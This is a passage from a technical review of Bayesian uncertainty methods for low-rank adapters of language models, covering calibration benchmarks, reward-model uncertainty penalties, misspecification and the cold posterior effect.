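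Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) defend this choice in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They argue that pretraining uses so much data that large models are already fairly well calibrated, whereas fine-tuning on a small data set makes them overconfident. This argument is reasonable for typical questions, but a model that is well calibrated on average can still be confidently wrong about an unusual one.

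### How the main methods set the spread

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an ordinary trained adapter. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights, with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.

Here F is the Fisher information, which estimates the curvature of the loss, and λ is the precision of a zero-mean Gaussian prior. The full F would have 6 million rows, so the method computes a separate block for each layer, approximates each block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, and stores the larger of these in low-rank form. To make a prediction, it replaces the network with its linear expansion around the trained weights. This gives a Gaussian over the logits, and the method draws random samples from it and averages the resulting probabilities. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same curvature approximations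 to a fixed checkpoint, without fine-tuning an adapter.

Laplace-LoRA doesn't minimise a KL divergence. The user chooses λ to maximise an approximation to the evidence or to minimise the loss on a validation set. In directions that the data do not constrain, the variance is 1/λ.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the spread during training. It gives each entry of A an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. At every step it draws a random A, runs the model, and adjusts the means and standard deviations along the gradient of the ELBO. B stays a single matrix. It starts at zero, and Wang and colleagues found that making it random too would add so much noise early in training that the method would need an impractical number of draws. Keeping B a single matrix also removes the sign symmetry that gives both factors a posterior mean of exactly zero.

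The drawback is that all the uncertainty lies in the column space of B. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs and a rank-8 adapter, that space has only 8 dimensions out of 4,096. The prior on the update BA also depends on B, because a standard normal prior on A gives each column of BA the covariance BBᵀ. Training B therefore changes both the prior and the posterior that q is supposed to approximate.

BLoB also puts a weight β on the KL term. Minimising

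−E_q[ log p(D | w) ] + β KL(q||prior)

is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to a density proportional to p(D | w)^(1/β) p(w). With β = 0.1, each training example counts as ten. The objective is the reverse KL to the actual posterior only when β = 1.

IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, is an optimiser that replaces the usual AdamW. It maintains a factorised Gaussian over all the adapter weights. Each step draws weights from this Gaussian, computes a gradient, and updates both the mean and a running estimate h of the curvature. The variance of each weight is

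1 / (N(h + δ)),

where δ is the weight decay and N an effective sample size. If N equals the number of training examples, IVON minimises the reverse KL. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) also examines changing N after training. Doubling it halves every variance but leaves the means and the ratios between variances alone, so N directly controls the overall scale that the recovery theorems leave undetermined.

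*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to an adapter BA without further training. It uses a singular value decomposition, B = U diag(s) Vᵀ, to rewrite the adapter as the product of U diag(s) and VᵀA, and adds noise with standard deviation σ/s_k to row k of the second factor. Multiplying by diag(s) cancels the s_k, so the full weight matrix receives noise of size σ in every direction B can reach, however tightly the data constrain that direction. The noise doesn't depend on how the adapter is factorised, which is useful because BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA) for any invertible G. A binary search finds the largest σ that keeps the loss on a chosen data set within a tolerance. The paper proves that this search is equivalent to a KL-regularised variational problem under certain conditions, but the search doesn't itself minimise a reverse KL.

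ScalaBL, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), treats far fewer parameters as random than BLoB does. It uses the update B diag(z) A, where z has r entries and r is the adapter's rank, and places a factorised Gaussian over z alone. At rank 8, this takes 16 variational parameters per adapted matrix, while BLoB needs 32,768 standard deviations for a matrix with 4,096 inputs.

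| Method | What is random | What sets the spread | Does it minimise a reverse KL? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | curvature at the trained weights, and λ | no |
| BLoB | A | ELBO with weight β | yes, to the posterior given B if β = 1 |
| IVON | A and B | ELBO with effective sample size N | yes, if N is the number of examples |
| Training-free | A | loss tolerance | not directly |
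| ScalaBL | r numbers per matrix | ELBO with weight β | yes, to the posterior given A and B if β = 1 |
| SWAG | A and B | spread of the weights during training | no |

*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) applies SWAG to adapters. Farquhar and colleagues used the same method on image classifiers.

Newer methods mostly change the variational family. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both LoRA factors random and uses a normalising flow, an invertible network that can reshape a Gaussian into other distributions. Its training takes 1.23 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses random on-off masks instead of Gaussian noise. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the amount of noise depend on the input. This may improve predictions, but a posterior over weights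 is the same for every input, so the input-dependent distribution does not approximate one in the usual sense.

*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) restricts variational inference to the last layer. With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, a softmax last layer has a log-concave posterior, so a Gaussian reverse-KL fit has a unique minimum. Log-concavity is one condition of Margossian and Saul's theorem on the mean, but the theorem also requires symmetry, which such a posterior rarely has. In the paper's experiments, variational training of the last layer gave better calibration than a Laplace approximation of all the adapter layers, and adding a Laplace step to the last layer improved calibration further.

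### The same tiny adapter under each method

We can work out most of these methods by hand on the earlier two-weight adapter, whose output is ab. We assume an average observation of 1 with precision 10 and standard normal priors on a and b.

| Approximation | Mean of ab | Standard deviation of ab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Laplace, joint curvature of a and b | 0.90 | 0.31 |
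| Laplace, separate curvature for each factor | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Reverse KL, both factors random | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| BLoB or ScalaBL, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| BLoB or ScalaBL, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

All the fits with β = 1 and both Laplace fits have a mean within 0.06 of the exact value. The standard deviations vary more, partly because Laplace-LoRA's layer-by-layer curvature omits the correlation between a and b. This correlation is strongly negative because the data constrain the product ab tightly, and omitting it nearly doubles the output variance, from 0.095 to 0.18. Reducing β to 0.1 has a much larger effect, cutting BLoB's variance by a factor of nine.

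In a real adapter, correlations within a layer matter too. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Kronecker blocks with a diagonal matrix, calibration no longer improved consistently.

### Results on Qwen3 models

Samplawski and colleagues used rank-8 adapters, 5,000 training steps and four random seeds. The sampling methods averaged ten draws, and the ensemble averaged ten separately trained adapters. In the first experiment below, they trained Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on both OpenBookQA and five subjects from the harder MMLU benchmark. The MMLU columns show averages over the five subjects. Log-loss is the average negative log probability of the correct answer, so lower is better.

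| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss | MMLU accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.4% | 0.056 | 0.35 | 67.6% | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Temperature scaling | 92.4% | 0.033 | 0.22 | 67.6% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble | 92.0% | 0.057 | 0.29 | 68.2% | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 92.4% | 0.071 | 0.25 | 66.9% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
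| BLoB | 92.3% | 0.033 | 0.22 | 68.3% | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 91.9% | 0.026 | 0.21 | 68.6% | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Training-free | 92.3% | 0.041 | 0.27 | 67.7% | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest log-loss on four of the five MMLU subjects, although its single parameter was set using OpenBookQA questions. It made every answer less confident by the same rule, and this worked at least as well as a posterior on unfamiliar inputs. A posterior is supposed to help most on such inputs, because its spread can grow where training data are sparse.

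The benchmark may be too easy to separate the methods. Samplawski and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B already answers most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. On the similar ARC-Challenge questions, fine-tuning raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They therefore also used Winogrande, in which the model chooses between two ways of filling a blank. The pretrained model scores 51% on it, which leaves fine-tuning much more room to improve accuracy.

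| Method, Qwen3-8B | 640 examples: accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss | 10,234 examples: accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.0% | 0.23 | 2.61 | 85.9% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0% | 0.13 | 0.58 | 85.9% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Ensemble | 76.0% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 85.2% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.0% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 85.9% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
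| BLoB | 77.1% | 0.11 | 0.61 | 85.0% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 82.5% | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Training-free | 76.1% | 0.20 | 1.87 | 85.7% | 0.04 | 0.36 |

With 640 examples, plain fine-tuning answers 76% of the questions correctly, but it is so confident when wrong that its log-loss is almost four times that of a coin flip (0.69). BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA remove most of the loss caused by this overconfidence. The training-free method removes much less, probably because its search measures the harm from noise on the training set. The model's high confidence is justified there, so noise that would help on new questions looks harmful. With 10,234 examples, all the methods have similar log-losses.

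Temperature scaling had an advantage on Winogrande because the validation set contained 30,164 labelled questions, 47 times as many as the smaller training set. Someone with that many labels would normally train on them. The OpenBookQA validation set had only 500 questions.

Two other tests were more favourable to Bayesian methods. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method became much less confident in their wrong answers than plain fine-tuning did, though temperature scaling again did about as well. In an active-learning test, each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chose ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log-loss than the others, and ScalaBL did especially well. This difference could come partly from the selection rule, because the Bayesian methods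 chose examples on which their sampled models disagreed, while the others chose those with the highest predictive entropy.

### Good calibration without learning

The smallest model shows how little a calibration score can mean. These are Samplawski and colleagues' results for Qwen3-0.6B on Winogrande.

| Training examples | Plain accuracy | Plain calibration error | BLoB accuracy | BLoB calibration error | BLoB log-loss |
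| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 55.5% | 0.41 | 50.2% | 0.02 | 0.694 |
| 640 | 57.4% | 0.40 | 50.1% | 0.02 | 0.694 |
| 2,558 | 57.6% | 0.16 | 52.8% | 0.02 | 0.687 |
| 10,234 | 58.8% | 0.09 | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.676 |

With up to 640 training examples, BLoB learns almost nothing and gives both answers a probability of about one half, which makes it almost perfectly calibrated. Plain fine-tuning learns a little but is far too confident in its answers. BLoB learns as much as plain fine-tuning only with the largest training set. This resembles the two-weight model, in which a factorised fit predicts zero until the evidence crosses a threshold, but slow training could produce the same scores.

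Laplace-LoRA sometimes makes a model underconfident. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B, it answered 87.9% of the questions correctly but had a calibration error of 0.43. With accuracy that high, such a large error must come mainly from confidence that is far too low, which means the Gaussian over the logits is much too wide. The calibration error grew with model size, from 0.06 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.46 at 14 billion.

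Earlier papers report different calibration errors for this method even on the same model and data. For Llama 2 7B on the ARC-Easy questions, Yang and colleagues reported 0.05, while Wang and colleagues got 0.33 when they reimplemented the method and applied it to their own trained adapters. The scale of a Laplace approximation evidently depends a good deal on the details of training and tuning.

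### How much comes from averaging

In their Llama 2 7B experiments, Wang and colleagues also evaluated BLoB using a single model at the mean of q. The table shows results on Winogrande with 640 examples, and on college physics questions for a model trained on OpenBookQA.

| Method | Winogrande accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss | Physics accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
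| Plain fine-tuning | 69.0% | 0.30 | 3.17 | 28.8% | 0.30 | 1.66 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.6% | 0.29 | 2.71 | 30.6% | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.2% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 31.6% | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| BLoB, mean only | 70.9% | 0.21 | 0.91 | 31.9% | 0.23 | 1.53 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 69.1% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 31.6% | 0.18 | 1.46 |

On Winogrande, using the mean weights alone gives 89% of BLoB's improvement in log-loss over plain fine-tuning. On four of the five other data sets, the share is between 74% and 85%. On the fifth, BoolQ, averaging over ten draws lowers the log-loss only from 0.32 to 0.31, and the mean weights alone leave it at 0.32. Most of the improvement in log-loss therefore comes from how training with noise and a KL penalty changes the mean weights. Averaging matters more for calibration error, where it accounts for over half of the improvement on Winogrande.

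Assigning equal probability to each of four answers gives a log-loss of 1.39. On the physics questions, only Laplace-LoRA does better, and only slightly. The ensemble's figure is uncertain because the OpenBookQA results for the ensemble and for fine-tuning with weight decay are swapped between the paper's two main tables.

Yang and colleagues made the fairest early comparison of Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling. They held out 20% of the training data and used it to tune both the temperature and λ. Laplace-LoRA had a lower log-loss on all six data sets, by 0.01 to 0.05, and a lower calibration error on five.

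*Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that IVON improved accuracy on Llama 2 7B by 2.8% and calibration error by 4.6% compared with AdamW. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* reports that IVON also gave better results than Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. IVON was not among the nine methods in the 2026 benchmark.

### Nobody appears to have checked the posterior

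All these experiments score predictions against correct answers. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a language model's approximate posterior with a reference sampler, as Izmailov and colleagues did for image classifiers. Deep ensembles cannot serve as the reference because they sample from the true posterior only in special cases, although Samplawski and colleagues describe them as doing so in principle.

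In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that gradient errors during adapter training are occasionally very large and grow with distance from the final weights, which disrupts ordinary stochastic-gradient samplers. Their sampler limits the effect of these errors by taking the geometric median of three gradient estimates and clipping how far a fourth can depart from it. On OpenBookQA with Qwen3-4B, it reached 92.1% accuracy and a log-loss of 0.26, compared with 91.4% and 0.29 for temperature scaling, 90.8% and 0.30 for BLoB, and 86.7% and 0.37 for a basic Langevin sampler.

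However, the version they ran on language models does not provide a reference posterior. It adds Gaussian noise after each AdamW update and has no explicit prior. Sahin and colleagues note that even with exact gradients, normalising the gradient step without adjusting the noise can change the distribution the method samples from. Their convergence theorems cover a different step-size rule and guarantee only a small Fisher divergence. A sampler can achieve this while giving separate peaks the wrong weights.

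*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) samples adapter posteriors with explicit Gaussian priors. It runs chains at several temperatures and swaps states between chains at neighbouring temperatures, which helps them move between regions. It aims to estimate learning coefficients, not to test a variational fit.

A proper comparison looks feasible for a small data set. Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical run of 5,000 steps, with four examples per step, takes 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU. On the 160-example version of Winogrande, such a run makes 125 passes through the data. At that rate, a chain of 120,000 full gradients, the length that Sommer and colleagues used for small networks, would take roughly 3 to 13 days. Several chains could run in parallel, though nobody knows whether that length would be enough for an adapter.

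### Reward models

A wrong spread only lowers a score in most of these benchmarks, but in a reward model it can change a decision. A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to rate responses. In best-of-n sampling, another model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest rating. As n grows, the returned response is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates, a problem known as over-optimisation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an example from reinforcement learning, which optimises the same kind of rating. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the trained model repeats promises to "ensure quality".

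The paper applies Laplace-LoRA to the reward model and uses the resulting uncertainty to discount doubtful ratings. A simple rule of this kind is

score = mean − k × standard deviation,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's best-of-n experiments, using the uncertainty reduced over-optimisation.

If every standard deviation is wrong by the same factor, the error has the same effect as changing k. A Gaussian fit to a high-dimensional Student-t posterior with 3 degrees of freedom gives 58% of the true standard deviation, so using k = 1 with the fit is the same as using k = 0.58 with the true value. Tuning k against trusted ratings would correct this even if the factor is unknown.

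No value of k can correct errors that differ between responses. In the earlier example with 100 weights and one observation, the exact standard deviation of the output is 0.03 at the observed input and 1 in an unobserved direction. The factorised fit gives 0.30 for both. Suppose these outputs are the ratings of a familiar response with mean 1.0 and an unfamiliar one with mean 1.5. With k = 1, the exact posterior gives scores of 0.97 and 0.50, so the familiar response ranks higher. The factorised fit gives 0.70 and 1.20, so the unfamiliar response ranks higher. Changing k does not alter the fit's ranking, because it always subtracts the same amount from both scores.

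Laplace-LoRA can distinguish these two cases, but the prior precision λ then sets the penalty for unfamiliar responses. Where the training data don't constrain the model, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ halves the penalty. The training data provide no direct check on the choice of λ.

If the reward model were right and its posterior exact, choosing the response with the highest posterior mean would maximise the expected reward, however many responses one compared. Penalising uncertainty can therefore improve the average result only if the posterior means are too high for uncertain responses, either because the approximation is poor or because the reward model is wrong. The posterior standard deviation measures neither error directly, so the penalty helps only to the extent that these errors are larger where the standard deviation is larger.

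*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes later work that uses ensembles and separate outputs for noise in the ratings and uncertainty about the model. Its own method treats the reward as a hidden variable and infers it from a few examples in the prompt. The evidence for the Laplace-LoRA penalty comes from best-of-n sampling, which only chooses among responses from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning changes that model and can push it towards responses whose ratings are too high and standard deviations too small.

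## When the model itself is wrong

Even a perfect approximation to the posterior gives badly calibrated uncertainty if the likelihood or the prior is wrong. For models with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, a formula gives the error. For neural networks, much of the evidence concerns the cold posterior effect, in which a posterior narrower than the one given by Bayes' rule makes better predictions. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

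### The posterior has the wrong width

Suppose the data come from a density p₀ that the model p(x | θ) cannot match for any θ. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on θ*, the value that minimises KL(p₀||p(· | θ)). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that it also becomes Gaussian, with covariance V⁻¹/n, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. But if we could collect the data again many times, that estimate would vary around θ* with a different covariance, V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance. Writing ℓ(θ) for log p(x | θ) and averaging over p₀,

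V = −E[ ∇²ℓ(θ*) ], J = E[ ∇ℓ(θ*) ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀ ].

V is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak, and J measures how much the slope varies from one observation to the next. If the model is correct, V equals J and the two covariances agree. Otherwise the posterior has the right centre but generally the wrong width.

In the first section's example, an analyst assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The slope of the log-likelihood for a measurement x is x − θ and its second derivative is −1, so V = 1 and J = 4. The 95% interval is therefore half as wide as it should be, so it covers the mean only 67% of the time. If the true variance were ¼, it would cover the mean 99.99% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model to show that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

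Duplicated data have the same effect. If the noise variance is right but every measurement appears four times in the data set, the posterior variance is a quarter of what it should be, and coverage is 67%.

### How a wrong family and a wrong model combine

Wang and Blei extended the theorem to variational inference. A factorised fit has the same centre as the exact posterior, but it gives parameter i a variance of 1/(nVᵢᵢ). This is at most the exact posterior's variance, which may itself be too small or too large.

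A regression with two inputs shows how the two errors combine. Suppose each input has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. Let C be the inputs' covariance matrix, s² the noise variance the analyst assumes, and σ² the true one. Then V = C/s² and J = σ²C/s⁴, so the sandwich is σ²C⁻¹, which does not depend on s². The exact posterior uses s²C⁻¹ instead, and the factorised fit gives each coefficient a variance of s². All three are divided by n. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contain the right value in large samples.

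| s²/σ² | Exact posterior, any quantity | Factorised, each coefficient | Factorised, their sum | Factorised, their difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¼ | 67% | 33% | 82% | 24% |
| 1 | 95% | 61% | 99% | 46% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 91% | over 99.99% | 78% |
| 5.26 | over 99.99% | 95% | over 99.99% | 84% |

In the first row, the errors add up for each coefficient but partly cancel for the sum, where the factorised fit does better than the exact posterior. In the last row, the errors cancel exactly for each coefficient, but the interval for the difference is still too narrow. Good coverage for one quantity is therefore weak evidence that either the model or the fit is right.

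Wang and Blei prove that, with enough data, prediction error comes mainly from the model rather than the variational approximation. The exact posterior and the variational fit both shrink to θ*, so their predictions agree, but even the model at θ* does not match the true distribution. The analyst above predicts the next measurement with a variance of about 1 instead of 4, so the 95% prediction interval contains only 67% of new measurements, however large n is.

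In simulations, Wang and Blei fitted a Poisson model to counts that varied more than a Poisson model allows, and a 10-topic model to documents generated from 15 topics. Variational inference and HMC predicted held-out data about equally well once the data sets were large enough (about 200 documents for the topic model). They conclude that someone who wants good predictions should improve the model before improving the approximation.

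This advice does not apply directly to neural networks. The theorem assumes a unique θ*, an optimiser that finds the global optimum, and enough data to make the posterior narrow. When a network has more weights than observations, the posterior stays wide in many directions, and the choice of approximation can still change the predictions substantially.

### Colder than Bayes

A cold posterior raises the whole posterior density to a power greater than 1:

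p_T(w) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T), with T < 1.

A cold posterior raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T. If the posterior is Gaussian, this keeps the mean and multiplies the covariance by T. A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, as the weight β does in BLoB, and this generally moves the mean too. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered one with its prior variance multiplied by T.

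In the measurement example with a flat prior, T = 4 would give the posterior the right width, because the analyst had assumed too little noise. Statisticians who studied wrong models had also mostly recommended temperatures above 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite for neural networks. They sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 images. At T = 1, the samples' combined predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 1/10 gave much better accuracy and log-loss, and even at T = 0.0001 the combined predictions were better than the single network's. For a film-review classifier, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

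Using a low temperature or a reduced KL weight was already common. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that did so, one of them because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that worked well at T = 1.

They first checked whether their sampler was causing the effect. On small networks with data generated from the model itself, T = 1 was best, as it should be, and the sampler agreed closely with HMC. On the real tasks, changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. The remaining possible causes were the likelihood and the prior.

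### Augmented images

Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture, which is called data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared for the ResNet. The same sampler did well at T = 1, so poor sampling does not explain the effect there.

Training with augmentation averages the log-likelihood over the altered copies of each input. The result is not a proper likelihood because the implied label probabilities need not sum to 1, as Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one crop of a picture and 0.5 on another, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging the logs gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for "cat" and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for "dog",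 a total of 0.89. The total would be 1 if the network gave "cat" the same probability on both crops.

Each of the two crops also counts as only half an observation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) argues that augmentation therefore makes the model assume too much noise in the labels, and that lowering the temperature T corrects this. Setting T = ½ would give each crop full weight. But Nabarro and colleagues object to treating crops as separate observations, because a person labelled only the original picture.

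They instead built valid likelihoods by averaging the network's probabilities, or its logits, over the crops before taking the log. With a small fixed set of augmentations, they could compute these likelihoods exactly. The cold posterior effect remained, so an invalid likelihood cannot be the whole explanation.

Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews either, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment them. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood on that task. They used HMC and a prior variance of 1/40, whereas Wenzel and colleagues used a mini-batch sampler and a prior variance of 1. Either difference could account for the disagreement.

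### Labels that everyone agreed on

Laurence Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) offers a second explanation, based on how people assemble benchmarks. Suppose S people label each picture independently and the picture enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that all S choose label y is p(y | x, w)^S, so each example should count S times, which means tempering the likelihood with T = 1/S. A temperature below 1/10 would then require more than ten labellers per picture.

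Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They found no cold posterior effect on a real curated data set, but they produced one by imposing the unanimity rule artificially and varying its strength. Selection of this kind can therefore cause the effect, though there is little sign that it does in ordinary benchmarks.

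*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues more broadly that benchmark labels are very clean, while the usual priors on network weights imply far noisier ones. The paper uses Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. Multiplying both the prior covariance and the noise variance by T leaves the predicted mean unchanged and multiplies its variance by T, so a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with less noise and a narrower prior. The effect can therefore appear even with exact inference, whenever the original model overstates the noise.

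### Priors on the weights

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior most. When they drew random ResNets from a standard normal prior, each network predicted the same few classes for nearly every picture. The effect grew with the network's depth and width, and changing the prior variance did not remove it.

Noci and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. The prior matters most when data are scarce, so a bad prior should produce a stronger effect on small data sets. Under the labelling theory, the best temperature should not change with the amount of data. They report that the results strongly linked the effect to the prior. They could also produce the effect with a bad prior alone, augmentation alone or selected labels alone, and concluded that it probably has no single cause and no simple fix.

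Better priors do not reliably weaken the effect. According to Noci and colleagues, an earlier study by Fortuin and others found that heavy-tailed priors reduced it in fully connected networks. Nabarro and colleagues add that in a ResNet, priors with spatial correlations improved the predictions but made the effect larger. In Izmailov and colleagues' film-review experiments, the shape of the prior hardly changed the accuracy, which was 86.6% for a Gaussian, 86.3% for a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% for a logistic prior.

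### When only the approximation is wrong

All these explanations attribute the benefit of cooling to a fault in the model. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show that a factorised fit can benefit from cooling even when the likelihood and prior are both correct. They prove that, in linear regression with a spherical Gaussian prior, the fit's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact posterior's.

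The earlier example with 100 weights and one observation shows this. The fit's output variance was 91 times too large at the observed input and 11 times too small in each of the other 99 directions. (Odgers and colleagues prove that such ratios always average exactly 1, and here (91 + 99/11)/100 = 1.) Setting T = 1/91 would correct the variance at the observed input but make it 1,001 times too small in the other directions.

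On real regression data, fits at temperatures below 1 matched the exact posterior most closely on training inputs and similar test inputs, while unfamiliar inputs needed higher temperatures, often above 1. So when cooling improves a factorised fit, the reason may be the variational family, the model or both. The variational family cannot explain Wenzel and colleagues' results, because they used a sampler.

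In a wide network, a factorised fit can lose the mean as well as the variance, and tempering the likelihood may be unable to restore both. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) studied linear networks with one hidden layer of M units and uncorrelated inputs. They set T = τ/M^c, with τ and c constant, and let M grow.

| c | Mean prediction | Variance of the prediction |
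| --- | --- | --- |
| below ½ | the prior's | the prior's |
| ½ | exact for the right τ | the prior's |
| between ½ and 1 | least squares | the prior's |
| 1 | least squares | exact for the right τ |
| above 1 | least squares | zero |

With 10,000 hidden units, getting the mean right requires a temperature of order 1/100, but getting the variance right requires one of order 1/10,000, so no schedule of this form gives both. The temperatures differ because the fitted mean comes from a single hidden unit, while all M units contribute to the variance.

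### Where the argument stands in 2026

Nobody has found one cause that fits all the results. Augmentation explains the original ResNet result best, since the effect disappeared without it, but the experiments with valid likelihoods leave the mechanism unclear. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods. Odgers and colleagues accept the older explanations and add their own.

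The effect also appears outside image and text classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes Bayesian networks that learn to play small video games by reinforcement learning. Colder posteriors performed better across five temperatures and 50 random seeds. Selected labels cannot explain this, because the training signal comes from the game, not human labellers.

The same paper cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering makes no difference to predictive performance. This agrees with Wang and Blei's result, since changing the width of an already very narrow posterior hardly matters. Temperature matters when there are few data relative to the number of weights, which is also when the prior and the choice of approximation matter most.

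### Which parts of language model training have a likelihood

The theory above assumes that the training objective is the log-probability of observed data, which is true of only some stages of a language model's training.

| Stage | What training maximises | Is it a log-likelihood? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | log-probability of each next token | yes |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | log-probability of the answer given the prompt | yes |
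| Reward model | log-probability of a person's choice between two answers | yes, given a model of how people choose |
| Distillation | agreement with another model's probabilities | only an average over imagined data |
| Reinforcement learning | expected reward, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | no |

Even the first stage only approximately fits the assumptions. Web text contains many near-copies of the same passages, and the likelihood counts each copy as independent evidence, as with the measurements recorded four times. Developers also filter the text for quality, which resembles the selection of labels. If they use dropout, the objective averages log-probabilities over random changes to the network, as augmentation averages them over crops. Some training objectives also include terms unrelated to the data, such as a penalty for using some parts of the network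 much more than others.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and a reward function scores them. These scores are not probabilities of observations, but one can still define a density over the weights proportional to exp(R(w)/T) p(w), where R(w) is the expected reward, and fit a Gaussian to it by reverse KL. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but has the same effect on this density as halving T. Bayes' rule prescribes T = 1 when R(w) is a log-likelihood, but it does not set T for a reward, so the width of the density depends on the units chosen for the reward.

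## Checks and repairs when the true posterior is unknown

Most people who fit an approximate posterior have no reference sampler to compare it with. They can still run five kinds of check, each of which catches some errors and misses others.

| Check | What it needs | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto-k | draws from q and the numerator of Bayes' rule | how unevenly importance weights fall on the draws |
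| Wasserstein bound | the same, plus the moments of q | upper limits on the errors in means, standard deviations and covariances |
| Simulation-based calibration | simulated data and many refits | how often fitted intervals contain the parameters behind the data |
| Reflection test | the numerator of Bayes' rule at two points per draw | how asymmetric the posterior is about the fitted mean |
| Held-out calibration and coverage | labelled data kept out of training | how well predictions match outcomes |

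Only held-out data can reveal a wrong likelihood or prior. The other four checks take the model as given and test the approximation.

### Pareto-k

The importance weight of a draw w from q is p(D, w)/q(w). A weighted average over the draws estimates the corresponding posterior average, and the unknown p(D) cancels because it scales every weight equally. The weights are all equal if q is the posterior, and q is a poor match if a few draws have nearly all the weight.

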